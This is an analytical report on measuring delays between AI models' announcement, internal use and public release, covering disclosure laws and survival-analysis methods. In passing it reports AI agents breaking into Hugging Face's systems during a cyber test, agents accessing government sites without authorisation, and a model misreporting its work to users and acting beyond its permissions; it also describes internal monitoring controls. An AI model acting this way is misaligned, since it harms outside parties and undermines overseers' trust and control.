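| First outside customers test Mythos Preview | By the end of March | At most 35 |
| Anthropic publishes the system card and announces partner access | 7 April | 42 |
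| Fable 5 goes on sale to the public | 9 June | 105 |
| Mythos Preview itself goes on sale to the public | Not by 5 December | Over 284 |

Only the last row gives the internal lag of Mythos Preview, and that lag is censored. The 105 days are a fair measure of how long the public waited for a model of roughly the same general ability. They understate the wait for the same ability in cybersecurity, which was the reason Anthropic held Mythos Preview back, because an older model answers some of the cybersecurity questions that people put to Fable 5.

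The 42 days measure how long most outsiders went without official test results. Buck and Anders round this to one month and point out that researchers therefore had some idea of the model's abilities even though they couldn't use it. Mythos Preview may turn out to have one of the longest lags on record, though a reader who saw only the 42-day figure might think it had one of the shortest.

Fable 5 has its own internal lag, which starts on the day staff began using the new model. That day must be different from 24 February, and it can't be worked out from the chronology of Mythos Preview.

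### Internal deployment in the GPT-6 Astra system card

The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the conditions for using the model inside the company but gives no start date.

The conditions followed an incident in which AI agents, while running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded with stricter controls on training and evaluation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber capability, at which its safety framework requires safeguards even if only staff use the model. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints and limited access to them. It also began using a system that monitors every session in which an Astra model uses tools and alerts people who can stop the work.

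OpenAI then added its own conditions for internal use. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before any internal use, then go through a period of restricted deployment before staff could use them more widely as coding agents. The company paused any work that did not meet these conditions until the work complied.

This last detail implies that some work with Astra began before the safeguards were complete. OpenAI had disclosed by 7 August that Astra might be Critical, so the work may well have started four weeks or more before general release. It could have consisted entirely of training runs and tests, which don't start the internal clock. If staff used Astra for real work during the restricted period, that period does start the clock. OpenAI also wrote that deploying Astra internally had shaped the safeguards for customers, which makes an internal lag of only a few days unlikely.

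The other dates OpenAI has published are easy to misuse. OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer, but that run was for future versions of Astra. The seven days between that restart and the 4 September release therefore don't measure how long the released model waited after its training ended.

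Gates on internal use, like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, could make internal lags easier to measure because someone has to decide when staff can start using a model. Without a gate, staff may start using it gradually, leaving no single date to record. Anthropic has committed to repeating its review for future models, so it should have an exact date for each, whether or not it publishes one.

### Why developers rarely publish the date

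Without a gate before internal use, a company may not know when that use began. Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model can move gradually from experiments to work on which the company relies. Engineers can also adapt one internal system into several variants and develop each separately. A public launch requires the company to choose one version and one date, whereas internal use can begin with a change to someone's permissions.

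Charnock and colleagues note that disclosing information about internal models can alert competitors to a new training run well before the product appears. They suggest that developers give such details to auditors and regulators first and publish them after a short delay. By the same reasoning, publishing a start date at general release should do a developer little harm, because competitors can use the model by then. The date would still give them an idea of how fast the company works.

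System cards are a natural place for the date, but developers write them for particular models, usually at release. A model that only helps with research may never get one. Such help can be important. When OpenAI launched Astra, Axios reported the company as saying that other models had played a significant role in supervising its training. Even when a model has a system card, the date may appear there only by chance. Anthropic gave the date for Mythos Preview while explaining its new review. For Claude Opus 4.6, it had given only a period, late-stage training.

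Outsiders have little chance of working out the dates. Customers complain about public models, researchers test them and journalists write about them, all without the developer's help. There is no such evidence about an internal model unless someone leaks it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. The government can ask an AI company for details of an internal model only if it knows or suspects that the model exists.

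### What the law requires developers to report

Rules in California, New York and the European Union now deal with internal use, but none clearly requires a developer to report the day it began.

| Rules | In effect from | What developers report about internal use | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months |
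| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 1 January 2027 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | An office in the Department of Financial Services, in confidence | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, when the obligations behind it took effect | How the model has been used, including to develop other models | EU AI Office | Before the model goes on the market |

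California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so it was in force throughout Mythos Preview's internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from their own use of their models. They send more specific summaries to the state in confidence, and the law exempts these from public records requests, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

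Other parts of government may not see the summaries either. One clause of the statute, as it appears on the legal research site CounselStack, allows officials to pass reports of safety incidents and employees' concerns to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it does not mention the summaries on internal use.

New York's governor signed amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they make the law very similar to California's and take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), applies the internal-use duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and covers models whose training took more than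 10²⁶ computing operations. Unlike California's clause, New York's allows officials to forward the internal-use summaries to other government bodies.

Both states expect developers to review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it or how much the company depends on it. Developers can therefore disagree about when the obligation begins, and it need not begin on the first day of internal use. Officials also receive summaries without the underlying evaluation data, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what a developer tells them.

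A three-month filing schedule may miss much of a short lag. Suppose a developer files every 91 days and starts using a new model at a random point between filings. Mythos Preview's system card came 42 days after the model's first internal use, and the chance that a filing falls due within that time is 42/91, or 46%. A 105-day lag would always include at least one filing, and a seven-month lag like GPT-4's would include at least two.

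New York's law also requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new model. The report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things. The law does not require the date of first internal use, which would let readers calculate the lag between internal use and release.

New York counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. California also ties deployment to third-party access. Giving selected companies access can therefore trigger the report long before general release. For a model like Mythos Preview, the date in the report would probably be the day partners got access. A researcher who treated that date as the general release date would record a lag of 42 days for a model the public still cannot use.

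Incident reports could provide indirect evidence. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. The reports must record whether the incident involved internal use. A report of one that did would prove that the model was in use by a certain date, though it might have been in use for months before then. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws, so a researcher would probably never see one.

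### Internal use under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's main source of detail on each model is the Model Report. Companies that sign up to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The law firm BCLP explains in its summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that for the most powerful models, these companies send the report to the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market. According to Charnock and colleagues, the report must describe the model's past and planned uses, including any work on building, overseeing or testing other models.

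This comes closer to requiring a history of internal use than either American law does. But if the report arrives only when a model is about to go on the market, lags drawn from such reports would be right-truncated in the same way as lags drawn from system cards. Kwon and Casper found that, for models not yet released, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's general safety framework, which describes procedures but no particular model in detail.

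Under a broader reading of the AI Act, the Model Report would be due earlier, before internal deployment, and its date would give regulators a good estimate of when the internal lag began. The Act treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include supplying it for the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper argue that this rule would cover most models in operational use inside a company if the company deployed them in the EU.

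The argument was untested when the paper was written in early 2026, and it conflicts with the paper's description of the Code elsewhere, which has companies submitting detailed reports only when a model goes on the market. The argument might also have little effect on American companies that limit early internal use to staff in the United States.

The Code does require reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. The deadlines run from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for less severe cases. As in the American states, such a report would show that a model existed by then, but not when staff began to use it.

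### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposals partly because the rules leave so much of the content to developers. They want companies to disclose what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. For companies unwilling to answer every question, they give priority to four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
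- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

They propose that developers publish a high-level account and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They prefer a regular, separate report to a section in a system card, because system cards can leave out internal work that does not lead to a particular release. Developers would issue a new report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever came sooner.

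Their list does not include how long each model has been in use, but this schedule would reveal some of it. If a model appeared in one report but not in the previous one, staff must have started using it between the two. With reports 90 days apart, taking the midpoint as the start date would be wrong by at most 45 days. That error is tolerable for a lag of seven months, but it could be as large as the lag itself if the lag is six weeks. The method would also work only if companies listed each model separately, and most of the proposed questions cover internal models as a group.

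Charnock and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal by Delaney and others that uses a different trigger for reporting. Developers would update a report when something invalidated their published safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This would spare companies from filing reports when little had changed. However, a company could start using a new model without reporting it if the old argument still held, which would make the start of internal use harder to date. Charnock and colleagues would still require a report if the company used internal models for new kinds of sensitive work.

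Any of these reports could be wrong or incomplete, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could not easily tell. They think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because published statements can be held against a developer later, but they also want outsiders to have more access. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR has since assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. Evaluators with such access could ask when a developer's staff began using each model and keep the date confidential until release.

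## Estimating the release curve from few and incomplete cases

A short literature search found no published survival analysis of AI release lags, but it did not cover forums or Epoch AI's own publications, so one may exist. The closest work found, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), instead models how long attackers and defenders need to get an equivalent model while the developer withholds its own. Its baseline averages are 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Commey chose these figures to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

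Commey also lists the time between announcement and published weights for five models. GPT-2 took 264 days and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 11, while Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had their weights published on the day they were announced. Commey warns that five cases are too few to show how common each pattern is. Kimi K3 was available as a hosted service from the day of its announcement, so its lag is zero under the definition of general release used here.

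Two other papers address related questions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) calculates how long a developer should let defenders use a model before the public gets it, using Claude Mythos Preview as a case, but doesn't calculate how long developers actually wait. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) plots models by "release date", which it defines as the day the developer first announced them, so its data don't include the lag between announcement and release. The paper found that the length of task AI models can complete doubled about every 207 days. The 117-day lag for o3 is more than half that doubling time.

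The estimates below are therefore illustrations, calculated from the hand-picked models in the earlier tables.

### The Kaplan-Meier curve for delayed models

The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, produces a survival curve without assuming a shape for it. The curve starts at 1 and drops only on days when a release happens. On each of those days, the calculation multiplies the curve by the share of waiting models that stayed unreleased:

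Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), taken over all release days tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of models released exactly tᵢ days after their announcement, and nᵢ is the number at risk, meaning those still awaiting release just before tᵢ.

Eight of the nine delayed models have complete lags. The calculation treats the ninth, Mythos Preview, as censored on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that partners who already had Mythos Preview would get Mythos 5 the same day, so Anthropic probably had little reason to sell the older model afterwards. Anthropic had confirmed the existence of Mythos Preview in March, so the wait had lasted between 70 and 100 days by 9 June. The exact figure does not affect the curve, because no other model came out after a wait in that range.

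| Day | Model | At risk | Factor | Share still unreleased | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | GPT-5.6 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% | 43% to 98% |
| 28 | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 7/8 | 78% | 36% to 94% |
| 64 | Gemini Ultra 1.0 | 7 | 6/7 | 67% | 28% to 88% |
| 70 to 100 | Mythos Preview (censored) | 6 | None | 67% | Unchanged |
| 117 | o3 | 5 | 4/5 | 53% | 18% to 80% |
| 175 | DALL-E 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 40% | 10% to 70% |
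| 264 | GPT-2 | 3 | 2/3 | 27% | 4% to 58% |
| 298 | Sora | 2 | 1/2 | 13% | 1% to 44% |
| 539 | GPT-3 | 1 | 0 | 0% | Not defined |

The median is the first day on which the curve is at or below 50%, which is day 175. Leaving out Mythos Preview would give a median of 146 days, and assuming that Anthropic released it on 9 June would give 117. The estimator avoids both errors by counting the model among those at risk on days 13, 28 and 64, then removing it without lowering the curve. After that, each release lowers the curve by 13.3 percentage points instead of 11.1, because the curve's remaining height is divided among five models instead of six.

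This is fair only if Mythos Preview was as likely to be released as the other models that had waited as long, and it may not have been, because its successor made a release less likely. In that case, statisticians would treat the replacement as a competing event. Following the model to 5 December instead would raise the share unreleased at day 175 from 40% to 44% and leave the median unchanged. Counting from its formal launch on 7 April would make its wait 63 days, one day shorter than Gemini Ultra's. The median would still be 175 days, but only narrowly, because 52% would still be unreleased after day 117.

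The curve drops to zero at the end because GPT-3 has the longest lag in the table. The drop is not evidence that every future model will be released within 539 days.

### How uncertain the median is

The intervals in the table come from Greenwood's formula, which estimates the variance of the curve at each point:

Var Ŝ(t) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × ∑ dᵢ / [nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)]

At day 175 the sum is 1/72 + 1/56 + 1/42 + 1/20 + 1/12, or 0.189. Its square root is 0.435, and multiplying by the curve's height of 0.40 gives a standard error of 0.17. The intervals use a transformation that keeps them between 0% and 100%.

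The 95% interval for the median covers the days on which the curve could plausibly be at 50%. It runs from day 13, when the curve's lower limit falls to 43%, to day 298, when its upper limit falls to 44%. The median delay could therefore be anywhere from about two weeks to ten months.

A few more cases would barely narrow the margin of error. Near the middle of a survival curve, the margin is about 33 percentage points either way with nine independent cases and 28 with twelve. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 96 delayed models. The formula is only approximate for so few cases, and it accounts for chance variation but not for the list's bias towards delays that people remember.

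### Adding the models released on the day of announcement

The curve above leaves out the ten of the 19 flagships in the earlier tables that came out on the day they were announced. A forecast made before an announcement has to allow for them, which a two-part model does. The first part is p, the probability of same-day release. The second is a survival function for the delayed models, S_d(t). Together they give

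S(t) = (1 − p) × S_d(t)

The numbers of same-day and delayed models determine p, while only the delayed models' waiting times affect S_d. An error in p therefore does not affect a forecast for a model already announced and withheld.

Before the announcement, the forecast depends heavily on p, the probability that a model is not delayed. By the Kaplan-Meier curve, 67% of delayed models are still unreleased 90 days after they are announced. A model not yet announced therefore has a 33% chance of taking more than 90 days from announcement to release if p is 50%, but a 7% chance if p is 90%. In the tables, p is 10/19, or 53%, but that figure mostly reflects which flagship models were included.

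Analysts who want a single smooth curve for every model sometimes replace each zero lag with a small number, but that number is arbitrary and the result depends on it. If an analyst enters the ten same-day lags as half a day each and fits a log-normal curve, a common choice for waiting times, to all 18 completed lags, the curve's median is 5.5 days, although no model in the tables waited between 1 and 12 days. Entering them as a tenth of a day would cut the median to 2.2 days.

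Analysts also need a rule for separating the two parts. GPT-6 Astra had a lag of one day, counted from its formal launch, when Axios reported that wider access would follow "in the coming days". A wait that short is closer to a staggered same-day release than to Sora's months-long lag. Some analysts might count any lag under a week as no delay, provided they apply the rule to every model.

### Choosing a shape for the curve

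The Kaplan-Meier curve moves in steps and ends at the longest observed lag. A parametric form, meaning a formula with one or two adjustable numbers, gives a smooth curve that continues past the data. Three forms are common, and each implies a different hazard:

- **Exponential:** S(t) = exp(−λt). The hazard is constant at λ.
- **Weibull:** S(t) = exp[−(t/η)ᵏ], where η sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is (k/η)(t/η)ᵏ⁻¹, which rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. With k = 1 the curve is exponential.
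- **Log-normal:** the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve. The hazard rises at first and later falls, as it might if developers fix most models within a few months but some get stuck.

The usual way to fit the curve's parameters is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed lags most probable. A completed lag contributes its density f(t) to the likelihood. Mythos Preview, whose lag is incomplete, contributes S(70), the probability of a wait longer than 70 days. Seventy days is the shortest wait consistent with an announcement in March.

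For the exponential form, the estimated hazard is the number of releases divided by the total days waited. Eight releases in 1,568 days give a hazard of 0.0051 per day, or about half a percent. The average lag is then 196 days, with a 95% interval from about 109 to 454. The other two forms are slow to fit by hand, so a computer is useful.

| Form | Hazard | Median lag | Unreleased after one year | Unreleased after two years | Released in the next 90 days, if unreleased after one year |
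|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 136 days | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Weibull, k = 1.09 | Rises slightly | 144 days | 15% | 2% | 41% |
| Log-normal | Rises until about day 46, then falls | 118 days | 17% | 6% | 26% |

All three forms fit about equally well. The best Weibull curve makes the observed lags only 1.05 times as probable as the best exponential curve does, and 1.6 times as probable as the best log-normal. Commey chose the exponential for its simplicity and suggested the Weibull as a possible extension, but with these data there is no good reason to prefer either. The three curves agree closely for the first year and diverge after that, when GPT-3 is the only case and a forecaster dealing with a long-delayed model would most want an answer.

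The Weibull shape k could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.8. If k is 0.6, a delayed model has a 49% chance of release in its first 90 days, but a model still unreleased at day 180 has a 24% chance in the next 90. If k is 1.8, those chances are 16% and 47%. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a long wait makes release more or less likely.

The data can count against more extreme shapes. The rising and falling hazards from the first section are Weibull hazards with k = 2 and k = 0.5, and both lie just outside the plausible range. A single fixed schedule for all releases fits much worse. With k = 3, the middle 80% of lags would differ by less than a factor of three, whereas the observed lags run from 13 to 539 days. The data are tens of thousands of times less probable under that shape than under the best Weibull curve. The table mixes language models with image and video generators over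 seven years, so developers could still follow a regular schedule within one period or for one kind of product.

Parametric estimates can also be sensitive to a single short lag. Dating Astra from its formal launch would give it a lag of one day and reduce the log-normal median from 118 days to 86. The Kaplan-Meier median would remain 175 days because it depends only on the order of the lags around the middle.

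### Why internal lags need a different estimator

Kaplan-Meier assumes that the analyst knows about every model at risk, including those still waiting. This is roughly true for the announcement lag, because announcements are public. Internal lags are right-truncated, meaning that the analyst learns of a model only after its wait has ended, so models still waiting cannot be counted in the number at risk.

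Medical researchers had the same problem early in the AIDS epidemic, when they wanted to know how long the disease took to appear after a contaminated blood transfusion. Nobody knew how many people had been infected by transfusions. Researchers could identify only patients who had already fallen ill, and then trace the date of infection. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) solved part of the problem by analysing the process in reverse time, counting back from illness to infection.

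An invented example shows how the method would work for AI models. Developers start using 12 new models on each of three dates: 1 January, 1 March and 1 May. In each group, four models reach general release after two months, four after four months and four after six months. A researcher collects the data on 1 July, including that day's releases, and learns only about models that have already been released.

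| Internal use began | Longest lag that could appear by 1 July | Lag of 2 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 6 months | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 March | 4 months | 4 | 4 | Not yet released | 4 |
| 1 May | 2 months | 4 | Not yet released | Not yet released | 8 |
| Recorded in total | | 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The true average lag is four months, but the 24 recorded models average 3.3. Half of them have a lag of two months, compared with a true share of one third. The bias would grow if developers announced more models over time, because a larger share of the data would come from recent groups. If the groups had 6, 12 and 24 models with the same mix of lags, the recorded average would be 2.9 months.

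The correction starts from the longest lag. Only models announced in January were early enough for a six-month lag to be observed. Of those 12, four took six months, so a third of all lags are six months and two-thirds are shorter. For a four-month lag, models announced in March were early enough too. Among the January and March models, 16 had lags of four months or less, and eight of those took exactly four. Half of the shorter lags are therefore four months and the other half are two months. Each makes up 2/3 × 1/2, or one-third, of all lags, which matches the true distribution.

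Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the general formula for lags measured in whole units of time:

F̂(t) = ∏ (1 − Dⱼ/Mⱼ), taken over all lags j longer than t

F̂(t) is the estimated share of lags no longer than t. Dⱼ is the number of models with a lag of exactly j, and Mⱼ is the number with a lag of j or less that were announced early enough for a lag of j to appear in the data. Dⱼ/Mⱼ is a hazard in reverse, the chance that a lag is exactly j given that it is no longer than j.

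Even in this tidy example, with exact dates for 24 models, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the share released within two months runs from 14% to 54%. No model in the public record has both dates, so the method cannot yet estimate real internal lags.

### What the correction cannot recover

The reverse-time estimator gives the distribution only of lags short enough to have appeared in the data. Suppose that developers had started using another 12 models on 1 January and that none had been released by 1 July. The researcher's records and estimates would be the same, but only half of January's models, instead of all of them, would have been released within six months. Seaman and colleagues explain that if the longest possible lag exceeds the period covered, researchers cannot estimate from the data what share of lags is longer than that period.

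This is a serious limitation for AI, because some internal models are never released. An internal OpenAI research model called IM1 was the main driver of the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Commey's account of the company's investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had since deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack, apparently IM1. Outsiders learned of the model only through the incident, and a dataset built from released models would never include it.

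A parametric form extends past the longest observed lag, so it appears to solve the problem. To correct for truncation, the analyst replaces each model's density f(t) with f(t)/F(c), where c is the time from first internal use to data collection and F(c) is the probability that the lag was short enough to be recorded. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* compares likelihoods with and without this kind of correction for drug side effects, which also enter a database only after they occur.

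The part of the curve beyond the data is still guesswork, though. Seaman and colleagues tested several methods on 304 people who had died of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom by 5 April 2020. The average time from symptoms to death was 7.1 days in the sample, but corrected estimates based on the gamma family of curves ranged from 19 to 36 days. Across all the models they fitted, the estimated share of eventual deaths taking more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample. Two models could fit the observed deaths almost equally well and still disagree widely about those yet to come.

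The earliest cases also have a large influence, since only they are old enough to show the longest lags. In the invented example, the estimate for six months depends entirely on the January group. Seaman and colleagues recommend stopping at a shorter lag when few cases go back far enough. They stopped at 31 days, which left at least 20 people who had fallen ill early enough for a lag that long to be observed. For AI models, this might mean estimating the distribution of lags up to six months and making no claim about longer ones.

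The method also assumes that lags do not change with the starting date. If new safety checks in 2026 lengthened internal lags, the longest recent lags would still be missing from the data, and the estimator would infer them from models that predate the change.

Changes in disclosure can also exclude early cases. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reanalysed 295 of the transfusion cases, all diagnosed between 1982, taken in the data as the year AIDS was first identified, and 1986. Anyone who fell ill before 1982 is missing, which removes some short incubation periods. Likewise, if developers began publishing the date of first internal use in 2026, models released before then would be missing. Among models first used internally before 2026, this would exclude those released quickly. An analyst would have to correct for both the early and late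 cut-offs.

Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's start date without releasing the model, so it does not belong on a list of models that were included because they had been released. A separate list could include every model from the day its developer disclosed internal use, whether or not the model was later released. Unreleased models would then be treated as censored, and Kaplan-Meier would work if it counted each model as at risk only from the day of disclosure.

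### Dates known only to the month

A lag is interval-censored when it is known only to lie between two values, which often happens when a source gives a month but no day. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) dates the DALL-E 2 paper and research preview to March 2022 and the end of the waiting list to September. Those months alone put the lag between 154 days (31 March to 1 September) and 213 days (1 March to 30 September). The 175-day lag in the earlier table falls inside that range, but it is counted from an announcement on 6 April, so even the month in a developer's own timeline may not match the event being measured.

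An uncertainty of two months matters little for GPT-2 but a great deal for recent models. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June and released it in July, then announced Astra in August and released it in September. From the months alone, either lag could be from 1 to 60 days. Placing every date on the 15th would give lags of 30 days for GPT-5.6 and 31 for Astra, but the actual lags were 13 and 28 days. This would more than double the first lag and shrink the difference between the two from 15 days to 1.

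It is better to keep the whole range. A lag known only to lie between a and b days contributes the probability of a release within that period, S(a) − S(b), to the likelihood. GPT-4's internal lag was probably between five weeks and seven months, and a future dataset could include it in this way without anyone choosing a date for its first internal use.

Turnbull's algorithm is the standard method for estimating a curve without assuming its shape. The analyst starts with a rough curve and uses it to divide each uncertain case among the days it could belong to, giving more weight to the likelier days. Averaging the results produces a new curve, and the analyst repeats the process until the curve stops changing. *Analyzing doubly censored data with covariates, with application to AIDS* extends this method to cases where both the start and the end are uncertain, such as an internal model whose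 developer gave only the month for each.

### Several models from the same company

All the intervals above assume that the models are independent, meaning that one model's lag gives no information about another's beyond the common curve. But seven of the nine delayed models came from OpenAI and shared managers, safety policies and, in some cases, commercial pressures. Without those seven, the table would have one completed lag, Gemini Ultra's 64 days, and one censored lag.

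A rough calculation shows how much this could reduce the information in the data. Let ρ be the correlation between two lags from the same company, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For groups of seven, one and one, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + 4.67ρ. The nine models therefore carry as much information as about five independent ones if ρ is 0.2, and fewer than three if ρ is 0.5. The table is not enough to estimate ρ, because only one company appears in it more than once.

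The same problem affects p, the probability of same-day release. OpenAI delayed seven of its ten models in the combined tables, while Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek together delayed two of nine. The overall same-day rate of 53% describes neither group well. With more data, an analyst could estimate a separate p and a separate multiplier on the hazard, called a frailty, for each company, and pull these estimates partly towards the overall average for companies with few models.

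Another common remedy is to resample whole companies at random, instead of individual models, and recalculate the curve each time. With three companies, many of the samples would contain only OpenAI's models or none of them, so the spread of the curves would depend mostly on how often OpenAI was drawn.

Models can also affect one another directly. OpenAI nearly folded o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately, and launching Fable 5 reduced Anthropic's need to sell Mythos Preview. A rival's launch or a government request may also change several developers' release dates at once. The two shortest delays in the table are for GPT-5.6 and Astra, which came from one company within ten weeks of each other, so they may reflect a single set of circumstances in the summer of 2026 more than two independent draws from a lasting pattern.

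## Models that are cancelled, replaced or withdrawn

Developers sometimes abandon models they have announced or replace them with newer ones. Treating these models as censored overstates the chance of release, and the error grows with the forecast horizon.

### Counting cancellations separately

The Kaplan-Meier estimator overstates the probability of release when an analyst censors cancelled models. It redistributes a censored model's probability weight among the models not yet released, as if the censored model would eventually come out on a similar schedule. That assumption is reasonable for a model that might still be released, but it makes the estimator count a cancelled model as a future release.

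The cumulative incidence function avoids this. It gives the probability that a model has reached general release by day t when developers may also cancel it. The usual estimate, called the Aalen-Johansen estimator, is

F̂(t) = ∑ Ŝ(tᵢ−) × rᵢ/nᵢ, taken over all release days tᵢ up to t

Here rᵢ is the number of models released on day tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still waiting just before that day. Ŝ(tᵢ−) is the estimated probability that a model has been neither released nor cancelled before day tᵢ, so both releases and cancellations lower it.

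Take five invented models, three released and two cancelled:

| Day | Event | Models waiting just before | Ŝ just before | Cumulative incidence of release | One minus Kaplan-Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Release | 5 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | Cancellation | 4 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 60 | Release | 3 | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| 80 | Cancellation | 2 | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| 100 | Release | 1 | 20% | 60% | 100% |

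On day 60, one of the three waiting models comes out, which adds 60% × 1/3, or 20 percentage points, to the estimated chance of release. The Kaplan-Meier calculation leaves out the cancellation on day 40, so it adds 80% × 1/3, or about 27 points. Its estimate reaches 100% by day 100, although developers released only three of the five models.

Even for estimating how soon models would come out without cancellations, one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate is right only if the cancelled models would have been released as quickly as the others. That is doubtful, because developers are most likely to cancel models they are having trouble with.

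Slower testing also lowers the share of models that are ever released. If the hazards of release and cancellation are constant at h₁ and h₂, the share eventually released is h₁/(h₁ + h₂). With a release hazard of 0.005 per day and a cancellation hazard of 0.001, that share is 83%. Halving the release hazard reduces it to 71%, even with the same cancellation hazard, because developers have more time to cancel each model.

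### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled on 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

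Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, considered GPT-6.1 Astra too unreliable to release. She said it had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects, deception and what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It would also continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

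The two faults may be related to the improvement. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

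News organisations described the decision differently. The Journal said OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, while the Associated Press said it was "delaying" it. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) called it a cancellation. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggested a delay, but the summary said OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. An analyst who codes outcomes from headlines could therefore record the same event as either censoring or a competing event.

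The Journal's wording fits the facts better. Zeff reported that OpenAI would concentrate on making future models safer instead of fixing GPT-6.1 Astra for later release. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, compared it with GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. By then GPT-6.1 Astra had no obvious place in the product line.

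A company can reverse a cancellation, as OpenAI did with o3 after seven weeks. An analyst in early October would therefore have had good reason to wait before coding GPT-6.1 Astra as cancelled. The release of a newer Astra has since made a similar reversal unlikely.

The table below adds GPT-6.1 Astra to the nine delayed models under each possible coding. Its announcement date is set at 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed the model to reporters. An earlier date in September would barely change the results. Mythos Preview is censored under every coding, and the median is the first day by which at least half of all the models have come out.

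| Coding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released by day 90 | Released by day 180 | Released by day 539 | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 33% | 60% | 100% | 175 days |
| Delayed, and still waiting on 5 December (day 68) | 30% | 58% | 100% | 175 days |
| Cancelled on 28 September (day 0), or replaced on 17 November (day 50) | 30% | 54% | 90% | 175 days |
| Released on 17 November as GPT-6.2 Astra (day 50) | 40% | 64% | 100% | 117 days |

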